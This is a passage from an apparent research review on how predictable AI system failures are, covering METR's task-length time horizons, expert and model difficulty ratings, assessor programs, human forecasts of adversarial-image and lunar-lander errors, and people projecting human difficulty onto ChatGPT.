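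Liao and Sundar also consider that someone may produce cues to win trust. The mist in Brunswik's example makes a house look far away without anyone intending it, but a company may profit if its chatbot sounds sure of itself. They therefore recommend cues that truthfully reflect how trustworthy a system is and that the maker of an untrustworthy system would find costly to fake. Cue validity can therefore change with the designers' incentives, but a lens model study measures it at one moment.

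Both models are conceptual. Schlicker and colleagues, who describe their paper that way, give no equation for combining their four conditions, and Liao and Sundar illustrate MATCH with a hypothetical case. To find out how much weight users give to a chatbot's tone, and how much they should give it, a researcher still has to collect answers, errors and judgements and fit the two regressions.

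## How predictable AI errors are from observable cues

How well people can forecast an AI system's failures depends first on environmental predictability (R_e), which is how well observable cues predict those failures. Researchers can estimate R_e without collecting human forecasts by measuring how the system's successes and failures vary with features of the tasks. Few researchers report R_e itself, but the success rates they report can often be roughly converted into a correlation or an area under the curve.

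### How long the task takes a person

METR, a research organisation, measured how AI success varies with the time a task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest take up to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, then attempted each task about eight times.

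For each agent, the researchers fitted the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the time a person needs. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a 50% chance and about 1.39 at 80%. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model had the longest time horizon so far. The Decoder reported that it succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. The longer task is 10.7 times the length of the shorter one, or about 3.4 doublings, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between them. Each doubling therefore lowers the log-odds by about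 0.4, which cuts the odds of success by a third.

| Time the task takes a person | Implied success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

Task length therefore helps predict failure, but the risk rises only gradually with length. Suppose a manager gives Opus 4.5 ten tasks of 15 minutes and ten of four hours. On this curve, it would fail about 1.5 of the short tasks and 4.7 of the long ones. If she flagged every long task, her flags would have a correlation of about 0.35 with the failures, and the area under the ROC curve would be about 0.69. Length predicts failure better when it varies more across tasks. If her tasks ran from one minute to 17 hours, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the correlation would be about 0.43 and the area about 0.78. If they all took about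 an hour, length would not help her predict which ones would fail.

Kwa and colleagues report a much closer fit. The logarithm of the time humans take on a task accounts for 83% of the variation in success between tasks, a correlation of about −0.91. But they average each task's success rate over all the models and all their runs, which removes most of the variation that makes a single run hard to predict. The manager has to predict one run by one model.

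The slope is uncertain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model where an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute a human would need for the task. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, this would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes rather than 27. Part of the gap may come from METR's method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a mistake in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve further, because the formula gives them almost no probability. When METR counted the later Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The log-odds of success would then drop by about 0.6 with each doubling of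 task length, instead of 0.4.

A smooth curve can also obscure ranges where task length barely predicts difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a more flexible curve. Overall, difficulty for the systems rose steadily with the time people need to complete a task, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Many of the tasks people give chatbots plausibly fall within that range.

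Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts by the same system at the same task usually ended the same way. If success depended only on task length and chance, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the scatter around the curve therefore comes from some systems being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, which cues other than length could in principle predict. The most direct of these cues is whether the system has succeeded at the same task before.

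Users can see some other cues. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They also seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

Task length is harder to observe. A user can only guess how long a professional would need, and METR's own researchers came within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time. If a task that looks like one hour of work actually takes four, the implied success rate for Opus 4.5 is 53% rather than 71%. Measured times are also scarce for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320, but it had human timings for only 5 of the 31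 tasks of eight hours or more.

It also matters whose time the user has in mind. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rate was in line with the contractors' times, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An expert who expects a job to take them 15 minutes may therefore be too optimistic about an agent's chances. The same job might take a newcomer between 75 minutes and four and a half hours, which on the Opus 4.5 curve means a success rate between 69% and 51% instead of 85%.

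Outside software, the evidence that AI systems fail more often on longer tasks is mixed. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office documents, both agents and people scored lower on tasks that took people longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on tasks from many occupations, found only a weak decline in success as tasks got longer. For questions about videos, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used video length instead of human working time and found its link with difficulty too weak to estimate a time horizon. The rate at which success falls with task length in software is therefore a poor guide to other work, such as legal drafting.

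### How hard people find the task

People can also judge difficulty directly. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers published after March 2025. The researchers turned off web search so that the models could not look up the results. Experts in the matching subfields answered the same questions. Both the models and the experts rated, from 1 to 5, how difficult each question was and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

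The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose with how feasible they rated a question, from about 5% on those they considered infeasible to about 80% on those they considered most feasible. The models were also more accurate on questions that the experts rated feasible and less accurate on those they rated difficult.

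The 80% figure is the experts' accuracy on questions they gave the top feasibility rating, not the models' accuracy. If the experts' accuracy was never below 5% at any rating, their overall accuracy of 20% means they gave the top rating at most a fifth of the time. Most people who ask a chatbot about chemistry could not produce such ratings. Three-quarters of these experts had doctorates, and they had just tried to answer the question themselves.

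A question's difficulty rating can help predict whether an AI system will fail without identifying any questions on which the system is safe to rely on. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports that, in several families of language models, questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But making the models larger and training them further with human feedback did not produce a range of easy questions on which the models made no errors, or on which people checking the answers could reliably spot the errors.

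Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of easy questions wrong and 60% of hard ones. How hard a question is for people then separates the chatbot's errors from its successes quite well. But if a student asks 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones, she will get 9 wrong answers to the easy questions and 12 to the hard ones. If she checks only the hard ones, she will miss 43% of the errors.

Zhou and colleagues also found that earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. In a press notice about the work, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that supervision by users is not the solution because people rely on the models too much. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion,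 because people may miss wrong answers to hard questions they read once but still catch errors when checking is easy, as when a programmer runs the code.

The models in the *Nature* paper are now several generations old. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call these examples anecdotal, and such a collection can show that the failures still occurred but not how often. A more recent and systematic analysis, published by METR in 2026, also found that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. METR cites research suggesting that people, too, fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. It may be unrealistic to expect any system to have an error-free region, and the error rate on easy tasks is the more useful figure.

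How hard a task is for humans does not always predict whether an AI will fail at it. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that ChatGPT's errors on maths problems did not follow how hard the problems were for humans. Whether human difficulty is a good cue has to be checked for each kind of task.

### The model's own confidence

A language model can also rate its own answers. In SciPredict, these ratings barely predicted which answers were right. The models got about 20% of the questions right whatever confidence they stated, so the area under the curve was about 0.5, which is chance level. Their accuracy also did not consistently fall as their difficulty ratings rose. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts chosen by experts, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, but stated confidence hardly changed.

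Stated confidence has been a better guide to errors elsewhere. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to forecast other models' test scores and state its confidence in each forecast. In a trial on 79 newly published results, with web search allowed, the average error was 14.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It was 9.3 points for the 23 forecasts with more than 50% confidence and about 16 for the rest. Park and colleagues note that this difference doesn't establish that the confidence values are well calibrated.

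The two results concern different tasks, and 79 forecasts is a small sample. Still, a user who has found a model's confidence informative on one kind of question has little reason to expect the same on another. Users can at least get this cue by asking the model for it, and many studies display it automatically.

Users usually can't see the signals inside a model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each, but many commercial services don't release these probabilities. Sehwag and colleagues note that similar probabilities can help identify a classifier's mistakes. However, a language model's probabilities describe single tokens rather than whole claims, so a low probability may reflect a choice between "Paris" and "the French capital" rather than uncertainty about the fact. Researchers have tried combining token probabilities into one score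 for a claim, with limited success.

### Programs that predict another system's errors

Researchers can test many cues together, rather than one at a time, by training a second program on a system's past successes and failures. This program, called an *assessor*, estimates the chance that the system will succeed on a new case before the system has produced an answer. The assessor's accuracy is a lower bound on how predictable the errors are from the information it receives. It may exceed the lens model's R_e because an assessor can combine cues nonlinearly.

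*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced one such method, called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It replaces a single difficulty rating with a profile of what a question demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the method, explains that a language model rates each question against written rubrics, which define levels of many kinds of reasoning and knowledge that a fully competent solver would need. The assessor then learns how a given AI system's failures depend on the resulting profile.

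A demand profile can separate questions that a difficulty rating would treat alike. A student may find a long multiplication and the date of an obscure battle equally hard, but a system may be strong at only one of them, because the multiplication requires many exact steps and the date requires rare knowledge. In the 2025 paper, assessors based on demand profiles predicted success on individual questions better than assessors based on the text alone, most clearly on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

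An ordinary user could in principle apply the rubrics herself, because they are readable and refer only to the question. In practice she would need software, because she would have to rate every question on many scales and know the system's record on each. The method still shows that the question contains useful information.

In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) trained "mentor" networks to predict the errors of another image-recognition network, the "mentee". Mentors learned especially well from the mentee's errors on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes. Mentors trained on those errors could also predict the mentee's errors on ordinary images and on images unlike its training data. In tests based on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best mentor predicted all these types of error better than simpler ones did.

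The mentor's success means that the image contains signs of the coming error, but people may not be able to see them. Small adversarial changes, for example, are often invisible to people. A hospital could run a mentor beside its scan-reading program and show the radiologist a warning, even when the radiologist might see no sign of the error in the scan itself.

Park and colleagues had language models forecast a system's overall score on a test, rather than its success on individual questions. The models read a description of the test, with its name and results removed, and predicted the score GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved. For 1,523 results published in 2025, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.8 points on average and had a correlation of 0.62 with the true scores. Forecasts from Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, were off by 19.6 points, with a correlation of 0.41. Always guessing the average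 score would have been off by 23.0 points.

GPT-5 was better at ranking parts of the same test than at predicting their exact scores, especially when the scores were far apart. Such a ranking could help someone decide which of two kinds of task to check more closely, even if both predicted scores were wrong.

Park and colleagues read the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy. In 34% of them, the forecast was too close to the score that random guessing would give. In 32%, the forecaster had underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several dependent steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step problem only 35% of the time. In another 22%, the forecaster had assumed that a model's general ability would carry over equally well to every kind of task.

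These forecasters used cues that people can also read in a task description. When Park and colleagues changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions, from 2 up to 20, GPT-5 predicted lower scores for longer lists in every case, by 15.6 points on average. They did not check whether GPT-4's real scores would have fallen in the same way, so the result does not show how valid the cue was.

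### When a new model replaces the old one

Developers replace AI models every few months, and a cue that predicts one model's errors may not predict the next one's. Task length seems to remain largely useful across models. METR found that its curves relating success to task length best predicted results on unseen tasks when all models shared the same slope and differed only in their time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found the same with a larger set of models. With a shared slope, a better model succeeds more often at every task length, but it is still more likely to fail on long tasks than on short ones.

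Suppose the manager's company replaces Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, and the slope stays the same. On average, the new model will fail about 0.9 of her ten short tasks, down from 1.5, and 3.4 of her ten long ones, down from 4.7. If she keeps flagging the long tasks, her discrimination will be about the same as before, with an area under the curve of about 0.68. But her calibration will get worse, because if she keeps saying that a four-hour task has a 47% chance of failure, she will now be too pessimistic.

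The task itself can also be a cue. Kwa and colleagues found that different models' success rates across tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73, so the tasks an old model failed are a fair guide to those a new model will fail.

Improvement can be very uneven, though. METR compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the publicly available tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered. On four machine-learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours of human work, the success rates rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%. The shared curve would predict a rise from 43% to only about 56% for tasks of that length. On another task, which required local research, both models failed every time.

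The comparison exaggerates the typical gain, because METR left out tasks on which Opus 4.5 had no room to improve. The tasks were also public, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the jump is mainly due to a few tasks having a large effect on the results, and notes that Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at tasks that involve optimising something. A user who had learned not to give Opus 4.5 such tasks could not have told from the tasks themselves that this rule no longer applied to Opus 4.6.

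## Experiments on predicting errors in image recognition and control tasks

Even if visible cues predict a system's failures, people may miss or misread those cues. Researchers have tested this by asking people to forecast errors. Several experiments used image classifiers, which label each picture from a fixed list, and one used a program that lands a spacecraft in a computer game. In both cases, people can look at the picture or screen the system works from and consider how they would interpret it, but this helps only if the system tends to fail where they would.

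### Guessing the wrong label

Adversarial images include slightly altered photographs that a classifier mislabels and abstract patterns that it confidently labels as objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess the wrong labels that classifiers give to both kinds. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online, using five sets of images. They told participants that a machine names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers to pictures it had named surprisingly. Participants therefore had to predict which wrong answer the machine gave, but not whether it would fail.

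In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had labelled as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and one drawn at random from the other 47 labels. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Almost all participants (98%) did better than chance, and AlexNet's label was the more popular choice for 45 of the 48 patterns.

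A random label is often easy to reject. Someone shown an orange-yellow blob can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" on colour alone. In the second experiment, Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's own second choice, which was "pretzel" for the bagel image. In two other experiments, they showed all 48 labels at once. The remaining experiments used patterns like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with a misleading surface texture.

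Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
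| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "think like a machine" | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Solid objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

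The first column of percentages looks much more impressive than the second because participants needed only a very small margin to count as above chance. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine about once, so two matches were enough. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. All 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with AlexNet on fewer than half of the patterns.

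The 10% average with 48 labels is roughly what one would expect from people who are right 74% of the time with two. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the same ability to tell the right label from wrong ones would give about 12% accuracy with 48 labels, because any of the 47 wrong labels might look like a better fit.

In the "What is this?" experiment, participants labelled the patterns without being told anything about predicting a machine, yet they agreed with AlexNet as often as participants who were trying to think like one. People asked to predict the machine's answers therefore seem to have relied on their own impression of the picture. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, likewise report that in their earlier work people tended to assume an AI system's decision process mirrored their own.

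### How far the result depends on the images and the options

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. They took ten of the 48 patterns and offered four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the pattern, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the classifier had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The classifier had chosen its labels from a list of 1,000, with over 99% confidence. People could narrow that list to objects with roughly the right shape or colour, but could hardly tell which of those the classifier had chosen.

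The choice of pattern mattered just as much. For each of the same ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people five patterns that the classifier had given that label and asked which looked most like the object and which looked least like it. Other participants then did much better than chance on the patterns chosen as most like the object and worse than chance on those chosen as least like it, though the classifier was equally confident about both.

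They also used a different method to make new static-like images that would fool AlexNet and another network, ResNet-18. Participants agreed with the networks on these images at chance level, and agreement was not significantly higher than chance for any single image. On 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, participants who were given look-alike options agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance. So people can fail to foresee an error even when many systems make it.

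The journal published Chaz Firestone's signed review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He objected that the 2019 paper had drawn only a modest conclusion. Agreement above chance, he argued, was enough to refute earlier researchers' claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He also thought the look-alike labels proved little, because people had chosen them to fit the images and other people naturally agreed that they did. He accepted that the new static images produced chance-level agreement, but thought the limits of human eyesight might explain it. Dujmović and colleagues reply in the paper that people can plainly see many adversarial changes, such as a change of colour or pose, yet these changes mislead only the machine.

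Average agreement was above chance in all eight of the original experiments, so Firestone is right about the narrow claim. But the test with look-alike labels is more relevant to predicting errors, because a classifier with 1,000 labels has many look-alikes among them. Zhou and Firestone suggest that real situations may narrow the options, as when someone sees odd marks on a speed limit sign and knows the answer must be a number. In their digit experiment, which came closest to this situation, agreement was 16%, compared with 11% expected by chance.

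People have a limited ability to rule out labels that look nothing like the picture, but only for some kinds of adversarial image. Later work suggests that people and machines share some sensitivities. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that subtle adversarial changes systematically influence people's own judgements of images under controlled conditions. But this slight influence on perception does not mean that people can predict what a classifier will answer.

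### Unaltered photographs and visual ambiguity

Most people who use an image classifier will rarely see an image designed to make it fail. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, instead used natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that many classifiers get wrong. A classifier may label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

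In the first of five experiments, participants chose between two photographs and accurately predicted which one machines would misclassify. Someone could do this just by picking the odder-looking picture, without any idea of what the machine would answer. The next three experiments therefore tested whether people could also predict *how* a machine would misclassify a photograph, and they could. In the fifth, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, as they might for someone supervising a system, and participants could still anticipate the errors.

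Nartker and colleagues suggest that people can sense how hard a photograph is to classify. In lens model terms, the cue is visual ambiguity. The bird's shadow looks a little like the pointer of a sundial, and a person who notices this has reason to expect an error and can make a fair guess at the wrong label.

This explanation holds only if people use ambiguity as a cue and ambiguity does predict the machine's errors. Some images are misclassified by many different models. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin lesions that every model in its comparison misclassified, when random errors would have produced about three at most. Ambiguity in the images is one possible reason, but the paper also names others, including training data and designs that the models share. A person could notice ambiguity by looking at an image, but could not detect a gap in the training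 data that way.

Easy cases can also make people seem to understand a machine better than they do. *Do machines fail like humans?* (2026), which covers photographs distorted in different ways and to different degrees, argues that comparisons between people's errors and models' errors must account for how hard each condition is to perceive. If a test mixes badly blurred photographs with clear ones, anyone can predict many of the errors by noticing the blur, but this will not help them predict which of two equally clear photographs a model will get wrong.

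The way researchers collect natural adversarial examples can make errors both harder and easier for people to predict. For the best-known set, they discarded every photograph that one widely used network classified correctly, then picked visually clear pictures by hand from the rest. This removed some of the errors that people could most easily have foreseen, yet people still did well on photographs of this kind. But photographs that fool many classifiers are extreme cases, and people may find it much easier to tell those from successes than to spot the errors of one particular system.

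### A machine and a person at the same controls

If people forecast by imagining what they would do themselves, they should be better at predicting another person than at predicting a machine that works differently. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human control redressed* with lunar lander, a game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags.

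The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched recorded landings by a trained AI agent and by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the landing, and the participant guessed whether the ship would land successfully. There were 20 landings for each operator, 60% of which succeeded, and participants got no feedback between them. This task falls between forecasting failures and detecting errors, because participants saw part of each landing but not the result.

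Participants correctly predicted the outcome of the AI's landings 59% of the time, and the human's roughly 9 percentage points more often. Their forecasts for the AI contained some information, even though always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time. Among participants who knew which operator they were watching, the forecasts divided as follows:

| Operator | Failed landings called failures | Successful landings called failures |
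|---|---|---|
| AI | 54% | 38% |
| Human | 66% | 30% |

These rates imply that participants could tell the AI's failures from its successes only weakly, with a discrimination (d′) of about 0.4, compared with about 0.9 for the human.

Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to how each operator flew. The human usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then came down between the flags. The AI tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground to the middle. Anyone who has played the game would naturally see a ship far from the pad as a sign of trouble, but with this AI it was often part of a successful landing. The same cue can therefore predict failure better for one operator than for another with the same success rate.

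The gap was almost as large for a second group of participants, who did not know which operator was flying. Prejudice about machines was therefore not the main cause, and telling people they were watching an AI did not change how they read its movements. The experiment used only one AI and did not vary its flying style, so the results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. A program trained to fly like a person might be just as easy to predict as a person.

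Participants did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI than the human. They estimated that they had correctly predicted roughly 60% of the 20 landings in each set, for both the AI and the human. This was close to their actual score for the AI and slightly too low for the human. Someone who supervised both a person and a machine would therefore have no reason to take extra care with the machine.

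Participants who landed the ship more often in practice were also no better at predicting either operator, but they thought they were. They estimated their own accuracy about 2 points higher for each extra 10 percentage points of successful landings. Kandul and colleagues conclude that skilled people may be overconfident. The evidence for this is thin, since participants landed in only 10.5% of practice attempts and most never landed at all. The study provides little evidence about real experts, such as pilots who have spent years with one autopilot.

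### From chosen pairs to ordinary use

In a forced-choice test, people see two photographs and pick the one the machine got wrong, knowing that there is exactly one error. They don't need to know how often the machine fails or decide how suspicious a picture must look before they flag it. The test therefore gives a clean measure of how well people distinguish errors from correct answers, and with randomly drawn pairs, the share of correct choices is the area under the ROC curve.

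The area applies only to the photographs in the test, and the choice of photographs can raise it a great deal. Suppose the volunteer's judgment of how hard each bird photograph is has a correlation of 0.4 with its difficulty for the app, both are normally distributed, and the app fails on exactly the hardest tenth. Given one random failure and one random success, she would pick out the failure about 72% of the time. If the experimenter instead took the failure from the hardest 1% of photographs and the success from the easier half, she would be right about 85% of the time. On the survey itself, she would see photographs one at a time, with nine successes for every failure. If she flagged the tenth that looked hardest to her, only about 27% of her flags would be errors. That is much better than the 10% she would get by flagging at random, but much lower than a reader might expect from a score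 of 85%.

In their last experiment, Nartker and colleagues showed photographs in a stream, so participants could no longer compare the photographs in a pair. This change alone does not make the photographs typical.

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) had 149 people predict whether a classifier would correctly label single images as related to baseball or not. Participants saw three blocks of 20 images, and the classifier was right about 14 times in each block. Those who saw only the images averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions in the three blocks, fewer than the roughly 14 they would have got by always predicting that the classifier would be right.

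As with the spaceship, the total score doesn't show how well participants distinguished the classifier's errors from its correct answers. Someone who labeled six images per block as errors at random would average 11.6 correct forecasts, so these participants may have had some idea of where the classifier failed, but it cannot have been a very good one. Their confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy. Over the last two blocks, each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale raised the odds of a correct forecast by only about 13%.

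Visual ambiguity was probably of little use for predicting errors in this task. Participants sorted about 98% of the images correctly, while the classifier got 30% wrong, so most of its errors were on images that people could easily classify. Glasgow and colleagues had also chosen images whose nearest neighbours, by the classifier's measure of similarity, often belonged to the other category. That may have made the errors unusually hard to predict, while using photographs that fool every classifier may have the opposite effect.

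People scored slightly lower than they would have by always predicting that the AI would succeed, both on the baseball images and the AI's landings and on the questions about pictures in the 2017 experiment. Brunswik's representative design requires cases as they would arrive in ordinary use, and none of these tests used such cases.

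## Experiments on predicting which questions a language model gets wrong

People predicting when a language model will fail can rely only on the question and what they remember of the model's earlier answers. From the question, they can mostly judge how hard they would find it themselves. Researchers have tested how people use both.

### Expecting AI systems to struggle where people do

People who know little about a system may assume that it finds the same tasks hard as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection* and describe it with a model in two parts. The first is a theory of ability that people apply to each other. A solver has some ability θ, a task has some difficulty δ, and the chance of success rises with θ and falls with δ. The second part concerns the difficulty people assume when the solver is an AI system:

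perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. In one derivation of the formula, a person has only a vague impression of what is difficult for the AI, and the vaguer it is, the more she relies on what is difficult for people. The student in the lens model example, who relied mostly on how hard each question looked to her, would have a high λ.

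To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans would be a misleading guide to AI performance. They took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version) then attempted each problem once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone could solve. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its success.

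The researchers then paid 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's results and 222 others to forecast the results of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried to solve ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the other person had answered each one correctly. More accurate forecasts raised their chance of a bonus. Those forecasting ChatGPT were told nothing about human test-takers, so the instructions did not prompt them to compare ChatGPT with people.

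| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a random person | 85% | 30% |
| Forecast for ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

On average, people expected ChatGPT to solve 80% of the problems, which was almost exactly right. But they were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones.

A question's difficulty for humans had a correlation of about −0.35 with the forecasts for ChatGPT (cue use, in lens model terms) and about −0.04 with ChatGPT's actual success (cue validity), both measured directly. If difficulty had been the participants' only cue, their achievement would have been below 0.02. Dreyfuss and Raux report that the forecasts for ChatGPT did correlate with its results, but predicted them far less well than the forecasts for people predicted people's results.

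For each extra percentage point of difficulty, participants' forecasts fell by about 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for people. High expectations of ChatGPT may explain much of this difference, because someone who thinks a solver is very good expects it to manage most hard problems too. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, forecasts for people fell by 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may also have partly allowed for the machine being different.

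Participants had just worked on each problem themselves, which probably made them more aware of its difficulty than someone pasting a question into a chatbot would be. Projection would improve people's forecasts for a system whose errors follow human difficulty, as AI errors roughly do on METR's software tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore decline to call projection a bias. Someone who knows nothing about a system may reasonably start from how well people would do, and might learn more slowly if she ignored human performance.

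*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker link between people's own difficulties with trivia questions and their forecasts for AI. In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Among participants who got no feedback, estimates for the other person tended to rise and fall with their estimates for themselves. Estimates for the AI did so much less, and participants who thought they had done badly still expected the AI to do well.

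The two experiments are compatible if high expectations of the AI flatten the relationship. On average, the trivia participants expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than themselves, but another person to score only 0.8 points more. They also judged questions in sets of 12, which averages out much of the difference between easy and hard questions.

People also seem to project when they predict what an AI system will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. This supports the idea that projection is a general habit, but the participants predicted choices rather than errors.

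### What one success or failure does to expectations

If people judge AI systems by the theory of ability they apply to each other, a failure on an easy task should do more damage than a failure on a hard one. Suppose the student thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. She believes a strong one would solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one 80% and 20%. After one result, Bayes' rule gives her these beliefs:

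| Result she sees | Chance that the chatbot is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% |

The easy failure is so damaging because a strong chatbot would almost never make it, on her assumptions. But if the chatbot fails a fifth of all problems however hard they are for people, an easy failure reveals no more than a hard one. (The condition on failures in the paper's formal model has its inequality reversed, apparently by a slip. The logistic curves used in educational testing do behave as the argument requires.)

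Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in the second half of their maths experiment. Participants forecast whether ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their forecast. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a success or a failure on a problem that was easy or hard for humans. Successes on hard problems raised forecasts more than successes on easy ones, and failures on easy problems lowered them more than failures on hard ones. The fitted slopes imply that these differences were about 13 percentage points for successes and about 5 for failures.

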